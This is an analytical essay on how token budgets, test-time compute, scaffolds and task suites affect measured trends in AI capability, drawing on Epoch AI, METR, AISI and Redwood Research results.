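A model can also use more tokens because it is doing more work. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He proposes comparing the cost of an AI's work with what a person would charge for the same task.

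Suppose a person earns $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $5, or 5% of the human cost. If its successor completes a ten-hour task for $50, spending per task has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human cost. Greenblatt would not call this inference scaling, because a larger task takes more work whoever does it. If the successor instead takes $50 to complete a one-hour task that the first model couldn't do for $5, the cost has risen to 50% of the human cost. Starting from 5%, this second kind of increase can reach only 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before the model costs as much as a person.

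Greenblatt expects a model's costs to grow in proportion to task length up to some point, beyond which longer tasks require disproportionately more spending. He suggests that in areas where answers are easy to check, 8 times the test-time compute might double the length of task a model can complete. A better model could extend the range over which costs stay proportional, or it could only make better use of very high spending. He suspects that progress in 2025 mostly extended the proportional range, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

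He says the curves in his post use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show that 2025 fits it. A comment on the post suggests comparing the doubling time of the cost per task with that of the time horizon. If cost grew faster than the horizon, the AI's cost relative to a person's was probably rising. The comparison would have to use tasks near each model's horizon, because the average cost over a whole test suite depends on how many short tasks the suite contains.

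The distinction supports Ord's reading of the first reasoning models. MATH problems didn't get larger between Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7, so a 30-fold increase in tokens is an increase relative to human cost. But a person's time costs far more than a few pages of model output, so the model could use 30 times as many tokens and still cost less than a person. On benchmarks of long agent tasks, where newer models complete projects that older ones couldn't, much of the growth in tokens could come from doing more work.

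### Is longer thinking behind the 2024 acceleration?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 59 benchmarks into one number for each model. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single point has no meaning on its own, but a steeper rise in scores over time indicates faster progress. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

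For each benchmark in the index, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across reasoning-effort settings and hosting companies to capture the upper end of what the model can do. The index therefore doesn't hold test-time compute constant, and a reasoning model's score usually includes the benefit of its long chains of thought. This is a reasonable way to track the best available systems, but it counts any gain from longer thinking as a gain in capability.

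Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Reasoning models don't easily explain a change at that date, because the first of them came out five months later. Epoch's 90% interval for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before their release.

The method may have produced this early date, because Epoch required the two fitted lines to meet. Such a fit can't show a sudden jump in September 2024, so the steeper line has to start earlier to reach the higher scores. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted later models. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined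 mathematics score. The reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of the non-reasoning models.

In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* (2026), the fitted line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, and the line for other models stood at about 132.6. This jump of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the older rate, or roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Extended backwards, the reasoning line would meet the other line around February 2024, so a fit that forced the lines to meet could have dated the change months too early, even if reasoning models caused all of it.

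There is some evidence that reasoning models didn't cause all of the recent speed-up in AI progress. The best non-reasoning models also seem to have improved faster from the spring of 2024. In Epoch's data, their highest score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and then by 10 points in less than 11 months, to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That is about 11 points a year, much closer to the 14 points a year for reasoning models than Epoch's fitted rate of 6 is. However, this comparison uses a starting date chosen after looking at the data, and each score is uncertain by several points. If the speed-up in non-reasoning models is real, long chains of thought at test time can't explain it directly. Some of it may still have come from the same research, since developers could train ordinary models on the output of reasoning models, as DeepSeek did with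 DeepSeek-V3.

Epoch doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. Developers began using more test-time compute, more reinforcement learning and long chains of thought within a few months of each other, so a trend line can't show which of them mattered. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch suggests the lack of acceleration may be because developers haven't trained models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

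The three measures that did accelerate are also not fully independent. The index's 59 benchmarks include METR's time horizon and several of the mathematics tests in the combined score. All three measures depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically, so they are good evidence of faster progress in those areas but weaker evidence of it in others.

### Has the faster rate lasted?

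The best reasoning models gained 13.4 points on the index in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and another 12.5 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both rates are close to 15 points a year. If longer thinking had given only a one-off boost, the index would instead have jumped in late 2024 and then returned to its old slope. Extending Epoch AI's line, which was fitted to models up to Fable 5, gives a score of 165.3 for early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out that month, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave it 166.

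A steady trend could also result from steadily rising token use, so the lack of a slowdown doesn't settle the dispute by itself. But the increase would have to be enormous. Sonnet 3.7 scores 7.5 points higher than Sonnet 3.6 on the index. Suppose that the whole gain came from using 10 to 30 times as many tokens, and none from better training. From o1-mini to Fable 5, the best score rose by almost 26 points, about 3.4 times as much. If every further 10- to 30-fold increase in tokens added another 7.5 points, Fable 5 would need between 3,000 and 120,000 times as many tokens as o1-mini.

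Growth on that scale is very hard to reconcile with FrontierMath, where the newer model needed fewer tokens for the same score. The calculation is crude, because the effect of extra tokens varies between benchmarks and levels off at some point. A newer model might also gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens, but that would be an improvement in the model. Longer thinking probably explains much of the first jump, and perhaps most of it on mathematics tests, but it is unlikely to explain most of the progress since.

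Some analysts expected the faster rate to end by about now. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* warned that developers could not keep increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every few months. Within perhaps a year, that compute would reach the limit set by total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year, and progress might then slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for a similar reason. The index showed no such slowdown by September 2026, but the LessWrong forecast still has time to come true. Both forecasts concern training compute, so they could come true even if developers never reach a limit on spending per answer.

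The latest evidence suggests that progress has sped up again, at least at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, and attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Heavier use of test-time compute could also have contributed.

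The result also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate afterwards look like an acceleration.

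## When does a fixed token budget hide progress?

When an agent runs out of tokens before solving a task, the evaluator does not know whether it would have succeeded with more tokens. Statisticians call such a result censored. Censoring makes progress look slower than it is if it affects newer models more than older ones.

### How a cap changes the trend

Suppose an agent uses 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, and the evaluator allows 2.5 million tokens per task. The agent then fails every task that would take a human more than 2.5 hours, however capable the model is. Three hypothetical models, released six months apart, have true 50% horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours. The table shows roughly what an evaluator would measure under three different caps.

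| Token cap per task | First model | Second model | Third model | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 37 months |
| 5 million | 2 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours | 9 months |
| 10 million | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 6 months |

In practice, tasks of the same length need different numbers of tokens, so a cap usually slows the measured trend rather than stopping it. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work. If the third model needs only 300,000 tokens for an hour of human work, a cap of 2.5 million tokens limits it to 8.3 hours of work, and its measured horizon is about right. Under a tight cap, the measured trend therefore depends heavily on how quickly token use per task falls.

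*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks, because it used up its budget before writing anything. Doubling the budget to 230,000 tokens let it pass 32 of 62. The energy used per solved task also fell at least eightfold, because fewer runs ended without a solution.

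Like a token budget, a time limit can cut off runs that would have succeeded. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break cryptographic algorithms, and it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 either 2 or 16 hours per task. On the harder tier, the model solved 57 tasks only with the longer limit and 12 only with the shorter one, for a net gain of 45. The net figure is the better estimate of the effect of extra time, because the 12 losses were noise and some of the 57 gains probably were too. The extra hours gave the model time to build and run its attacks but did not make it more skilled at cryptanalysis.

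### How many tokens does an hour of human work take?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, its researchers took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of their own cyber tasks, and found the cheapest successful run on each. The number of tokens rose with the time a skilled human needs, roughly as a power law:

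tokens ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task twice as long needs twice as many tokens if α = 1, and about 1.6 times as many if α = 0.7. Using the run with the fewest tokens on each task matters because an average would also include tokens that agents wasted.

AISI sums this up as thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The figure for a week does not follow from the fit. If an hour-long task takes 2 million tokens, α = 1 gives 80 million for a 40-hour week. Models have used far more than that on some very long tasks, such as up to 1 billion tokens in a run on MirrorCode, in which they rebuild existing programs from scratch. But a model can use far more tokens than a task requires.

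The exponent could also be too low. The plot can only include tasks that some agent solved, so it omits long tasks that needed more tokens than any evaluator allowed. The longest tasks on the plot may therefore need unusually few tokens for their length.

The time a human needs for a single task is a poor guide to the number of tokens an agent will use on it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.32 between the two on SWE-bench Verified. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's result, because the SWE-bench ratings are rough estimates in four broad bands, while AISI's trend covers tasks from minutes to many hours.

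### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured how much a larger token budget helps on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment used five: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, and the hard subset of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a judge marks against doctors' criteria. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one simple scaffold. They also reused AISI's earlier results on two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

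Each run in the main experiment had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and each cyber run had 50 or 100 million. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model (context compaction). The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended early if a second model judged that the first was repeating itself. Each model made five runs at every task with feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five without.

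To draw a capability curve from such runs, they recorded the token count κ at which each run first reached its best score s. With N runs, the curve at budget t is

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

The last factor is 1 if run i had reached its best score by t tokens, and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimated score for every smaller budget.

They then compared the score at the largest budget with the score at the budget typical of published tests. For the two coding benchmarks, whose published tests limit time or turns, they estimated the equivalent number of tokens and used the top of the range. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

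| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the token budget beyond its usual level would add little to scores on the two coding benchmarks. For Terminal-Bench, the gain they measured was small mostly because they raised the budget by only a third, and the gain per tenfold increase is nearly as large as on FrontierMath. The starting budget explains why AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, since it measures from 1 million tokens to 10 million.

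The gains differ widely between models, with a spread of about 11 points around the average gain on FrontierMath. That benchmark is also the weakest part of the study, because the study used only 12 public problems from it, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

A curve counted as still rising if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was at least 1 point per tenfold increase, or only 0.3 points over that doubling. By this lenient standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on AISI's short cyber tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results were mixed on SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, with no clear difference between old and new models.

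Without feedback, the token budget was most often a constraint on Terminal-Bench, where 34% of runs used it up, compared with 8% or fewer on the other four benchmarks. Nearly all the remaining runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A larger budget can't help those runs unless the scaffold also gets the model to try something else.

### What newer models gain from larger budgets

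On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the short cyber tasks, newer models' scores rose faster with extra tokens once the models had begun to solve tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found little relationship between a model's release date and how steeply its score rose with extra tokens. Censoring by a fixed token budget therefore probably flattens trends much more on the first three benchmarks than on the others.

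They also compared model generations, counting a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. The fitted chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 63 percentage points between the oldest and newest models on FrontierMath, 49 on the short cyber tasks and 25 on Terminal-Bench, but by only 3.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Newer models were also more reliable on the tasks within their reach, except on HealthBench.

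Token efficiency improved less evenly across benchmarks. On the short cyber tasks, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest to solve a task. On SWE-bench Pro it needed about 80% as many, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam the number did not change significantly. A fourfold efficiency improvement makes a fixed token cap less restrictive on old tasks, but models also move on to longer ones, so the net effect could be to steepen or flatten the measured trend.

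### Why correctness feedback raises scores

In half of the runs in the main experiment, the scaffold told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the share of successful runs by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

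Without feedback, a model that answers 325 to the train question might stop there. If the scaffold marks the answer wrong, the model looks for its mistake and tries again, perhaps several times. The run ends as soon as the model submits the correct answer, 205, so it can't change a correct answer to a wrong one. With enough attempts, a model can also succeed by guessing, so the study left out the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

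Humanity's Last Exam normally allows one submission and gives no feedback, so these scores are not comparable with published ones. They also poorly predict the results a user would get, since a user who could check the answer would usually not need to ask the question. Feedback is more realistic when success can be checked outside the test, for example when an attack on a computer either opens a protected file or doesn't. The cyber results all come from runs with feedback.

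Even the runs without feedback had an advantage over ordinary tests, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. A model that submitted the correct answer, 205, and then changed it to 325 still passed. This is close to pass@k within a single run. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

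On Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, newer models tended to gain less from resubmission because they were more often right the first time. Allowing many submissions would therefore flatten the trend, while a larger token budget would steepen it. This pattern is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only six models.

### The cyber trend at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

Cyber tests gave the first signs that budgets mattered more for newer models. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI. Both ran models released through November 2025 with unusually large budgets, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage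 points.

Older models also gained from the extra budget, but less than newer ones. Evaluators had previously seen little reason to pay for longer runs, because many agents lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from errors. According to a comment under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, METR originally set its limit at 2 million tokens so that it wouldn't be a bottleneck, since the performance of agents at the time seemed to level off early.

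In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% cyber time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). These estimates used a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI kept the cap low so that results would be comparable over time and models would fail often enough for it to calculate a horizon. It acknowledged that the cap understated what the models could do.

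AISI later measured the trend for models released over the past year at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The fitted line was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For the current frontier, the larger budget raised the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the small budget and 40 to 50 days at the large one. A line that is 60% steeper would divide the doubling time by 1.6, turning 67 to 91 days into 42 to 57. The two accounts roughly agree, although the midpoints of The Decoder's ranges, 79 and 45 days, imply a line about 75% steeper.

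The larger budget explains only part of the difference between the earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, and the 40 to 50 days. The earlier estimate covers a longer period and ends before GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both of which did much better than the old trend predicted. With the budget held at 2.5 million tokens, the doubling time had already fallen from 143 days to about 79. The larger budget accounts for the further fall to about 45. In proportional terms, each step is about half of the total fall.

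The figures also imply that frontier models from a year earlier gained almost nothing from the larger budget. At one doubling every 79 days, the horizon doubles 4.6 times a year. A line 60% steeper adds 2.8 doublings in a year, or a factor of about seven, which is the entire gap between 2 and 14 hours at the end of the period. This and the finding that older models gained too can both be true, because older models could have gained mostly on longer tasks, which they still solved much less than 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was only 16 minutes at the small budget, and a 16-minute task rarely needs more than 2.5 million tokens.

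### How reliable is the 60% figure?

The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. AISI reported that the longest task in its cyber suite took 12 hours and that only six tasks took eight hours or more. If the suite had not changed, the 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in it. AISI had also said that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate horizons. The later estimates use a penalised fit, which keeps the estimated curve from going to extremes when a model succeeds almost every time, so they depend partly on the penalty.

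The two-hour figure is also puzzling. Within the cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. A model with these results should have an 80% horizon well above two hours unless it often fails on shorter tasks. Perhaps the estimate reflects such failures, or perhaps the later fit left out Mythos Preview.

These successes also show that the number of tokens needed per hour of human work varies between tasks. Solving an 8-hour task with 2.5 million tokens takes about 300,000 tokens per hour of human work, far fewer than the millions in AISI's summary. But no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that takes an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens, or at least 1.5 million tokens per hour. The human times for the longest tasks are uncertain, but the errors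 would have to be very large to explain a fivefold difference.

A study by Lyptus Research also suggests that a fixed token budget can hide progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models in the study had a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens, and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. According to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, giving GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. But the model retried only the tasks it had failed, so some of the gain would have appeared without extra tokens.

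AISI's small-budget horizons and the capability curves of McFadyen and colleagues both come from cutting long runs short in the analysis, so a run that succeeded after 4 million tokens counts as a failure at 2.5 million. A model that knows it has only 2.5 million tokens might work faster or submit an earlier draft. In the power electronics study, the agent used a notice of its remaining budget to stop in time. Cutting runs short can therefore exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget, and it would also exaggerate the steepening if newer models are better at pacing themselves.

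### When more tokens don't help

HealthBench is the clearest case where a larger budget made little difference. A model answering its medical questions has no tools and nothing to check its answers against, so it can write more but can't easily discover a mistake. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can run code or test an exploit. The HealthBench judge was also a small, noisy model, which may have missed some improvements.

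The flat curve applies only to a single long run. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted the best one, success rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro. Newer models usually gained less from dividing the budget, and three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath when it was divided. An evaluator who splits a large budget among many short runs would therefore tend to measure a flatter trend from older to newer models than one who uses it all on one long run.

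Long runs can become wasteful even where agents get useful feedback. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines open-ended programming problems, where a solution can always be improved, and rates solutions with Elo, the chess rating system. Agents improved quickly at first and then slowed, until starting over would have used the tokens better. Human contestants kept improving for much longer.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found that Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon hardly changed when the token limit in Claude Code rose from 8 million to 32 million. This does not clearly contradict AISI's result, because METR started from more than three times AISI's small budget, and 8 million tokens may have been enough for most of the tasks that Opus 4.5 could solve at all. A later model with a longer horizon could still run into the same limit.

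*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, covers many models and reports that performance levelled off at some number of tokens in every release period. That number grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. The lack of a trend conflicts with AISI's broad claim that newer models gain more from extra tokens, but not with AISI's more detailed results, where the claim held on only three of six benchmarks. The growth in the levelling-off point supports the case for raising budgets over time, since a cap that was once above that point can later fall below it.

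AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, since each model makes only a few runs per task. If the rest are real, the measured effect of a larger budget would depend on which tasks the evaluator includes.

### Are equal token budgets fair?

The same number of tokens can represent very different amounts of work, so a common token limit may not compare models fairly. Most agent budgets count everything the model reads as well as what it writes, and the scaffold resends the earlier conversation at every step. Suppose each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the context. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last, for a total of about 5 million. If it does the same work in 50 steps of 2,000 tokens, the total is about 2.6 million. A cap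 of 3 million would stop the first run and allow the second, although both would add the same 100,000 tokens to the context if completed.

Most of that rereading takes little computation, because the computer can reuse its earlier calculations. In one run from *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, the input grew to 164,000 tokens per request, but the computer typically had to process only about 2,900 tokens afresh. A limit on output tokens avoids counting the same text repeatedly, but it leaves out the computation needed to read long files.

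A token cap also ignores differences in price per token. Suppose model A solves a task with 4 million tokens at $1 per million, and model B solves it with 2 million at $5 per million. Only B succeeds under a cap of 3 million tokens, but only A succeeds under a cap of $5, because A's run costs $4 and B's costs $10. A spending cap is closer to what a customer cares about, but it makes the score depend on the developer's profit margin and on the date, since the price of a given capability falls quickly.

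AISI and Irregular suggest looking at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost every run fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that fail anyway. A budget near the point where cost per success is lowest gives each model a reasonable chance without much waste. But that point differs between models, so choosing it separately for each one means they no longer have the same token limit.

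Redwood Research's comparison with human cost shows that a fixed budget is much tighter for long tasks than for short ones. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 and a budget of up to 100 million tokens for The Last Ones. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2. If an expert charges $100 an hour, $2 is 12% of the human cost of a ten-minute task but less than 0.2% of the cost of a 12-hour one. Even $80 is 4% of what the expert would charge for 20 hours, so a customer could sensibly pay for a far larger budget than any in these tests.

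## What happens to a trend when older models are tested again?

The most direct way to measure how much a change in testing has distorted a trend is to retest older models under the newer protocol. METR did this in January 2026 for Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), a revision of its original estimates (TH1). It expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from Vivaria, testing software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source package from AISI. Estimated recent growth was faster than in TH1, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the software.

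### METR's retest of 14 models

METR had TH1 estimates for 33 models and re-estimated only 14 of them. Developers had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold that lets a model call tools. METR also skipped models that were far from the frontier when they came out, because they were unlikely to affect the trend.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
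|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using TH1 estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found covers models only up to early 2025.)

The long trend stayed at 196 days partly because METR had no new results for its oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and reused their old estimates. These models have a large influence on the slope because a least-squares fit is most sensitive to the points furthest from the average date. The unchanged figure is therefore weak evidence that retesting makes no difference.

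The change from 165 to 131 days in the trend since 2023 may be more than noise, even though the intervals overlap a good deal. METR points out that these intervals describe how much the answer would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1 and TH1.1 share 155 tasks, although METR revised some of them, so a gap of 34 days is larger than one would expect from the intervals.

The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The estimated time horizon fell 35% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and 57% for another version of GPT-4. It rose 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 289 minutes to 320 for the latter. Opus 4.5 was released 986 days after the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Calculated from these two models alone, the doubling time falls from 172 days to 151, and about four-fifths of the extra growth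 comes from GPT-4's lower estimate.

The 35% drop in GPT-4's estimate must come from the tasks or from random variation between runs, not from the new software, because METR ran that version of the model on Vivaria both times. It tested the model on the new tasks shortly before switching software, while the model was still available. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and random variation, and thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

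### The effect of the new software

METR also ran five models on the original tasks with both software packages, and three of those models on the new tasks with both. Comparing these runs can separate the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks. The table shows 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Original tasks, Vivaria | Original tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
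|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

The intervals around these numbers are very wide. On the original tasks with Inspect, for example, GPT-4o's runs from 2.8 to 12.4 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 106 to 1,258. Much of that width reflects uncertainty about which tasks belong in the suite. Both packages ran the same tasks, so METR compared the scores task by task with a paired t-test. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores in the two packages, and both did better in Vivaria. The apparent rise for Sonnet 4.5, from 122 minutes to 164, could be noise.

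GPT-4o came out 560 days before Opus 4.5. On the original tasks, the horizon grew 31-fold between them in Vivaria, a doubling time of about 113 days. In Inspect it grew 45-fold, a doubling time of about 102 days. A straight-line fit through all five models gives doubling times of about 122 days in Vivaria and 105 days in Inspect.

This difference depends almost entirely on GPT-4o. If the comparison starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, switching to Inspect lengthens the doubling time from about 115 days to 124. The switch seems to have made the trend slightly steeper between GPT-4o and later models, and to have had no clear effect after that. A chart that used GPT-4o's result from Vivaria and Opus 4.5's from Inspect would give a doubling time of about 115 days, so in this case mixing the packages would have made progress look slightly slower than testing both models in Inspect.

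Changing the tasks shortened the measured doubling time between GPT-4o and o3 more than changing the software did. The doubling time was about 101 days with the original tasks and Vivaria, 91 with only the software changed, 79 with only the tasks changed, and 74 with both changed. These numbers are rough because METR rounds the new-task horizons to whole minutes, which matters for a model with a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes. o3's disadvantage in Inspect also disappeared on the new tasks.

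METR doesn't know why GPT-4o and o3 performed slightly better with Vivaria, but guesses that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts. The newer software did not reveal hidden ability in GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models.

### Epoch AI's upgrade on SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that "key models" performed significantly better when they were re-evaluated. The changelog doesn't name the models or give their old scores, so it doesn't show whether older models gained more than newer ones.

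Some models often failed to call the tools correctly in Epoch's earlier set-up, so there was room for improvement. The new scaffold offers a shell and two ways to edit files, one modelled on Anthropic's API and one on OpenAI's. Models trained on either style now have familiar tools, though a model trained on neither might benefit less.

Even after the upgrade, Epoch's scores may still be lower than some developers' own. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post about Epoch's announcement, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's scaffold and 76.3% in OpenAI's own test. These figures are second-hand, and the difference is between two evaluators rather than between Epoch's old and new scaffolds.

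Epoch AI's default chart now excludes results from before the upgrade. This avoids mixing scores from different scaffolds in one trend, but it also removes any model that Epoch did not rerun.

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, has a similar break in its results. Vals AI's *SWE-bench* gives scores of 27.2% for GPT-4o, 47.4% for GPT-4.1 and 49.8% for o3, all with an earlier scaffold, SWE-agent. The company later switched to mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold of about 100 lines, and its leaderboard for that scaffold, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), includes none of those three models. Joining the two series would therefore introduce a jump of unknown size where the scaffold changed.

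### Do same-scaffold trends rise more slowly?

On SWE-bench Verified, scores for Anthropic's models rise faster over time when all the models are tested with the same scaffold than they do in Anthropic's published results. If developers' published scores rise partly because their scaffolds keep improving, the same-scaffold scores should rise more slowly.

| Model | Released | mini-SWE-agent | Anthropic's own score | Gap in points |
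|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 72.8% | 77.2% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 75.6% | 81.4% | 5.8 |

The first two rows come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. In the other three, the mini-SWE-agent scores come from Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), and Anthropic's scores come from Keenable's compilation in *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026).

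From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the score rose by 24 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 17 points in Anthropic's own tests. Part of the difference arises because scores cannot exceed 100%, but the rise in mini-SWE-agent is still about 23% larger when measured in log-odds. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a scaffold that suited it. Moving to a bare scaffold lowered that model's score more than it lowered its successors' scores.

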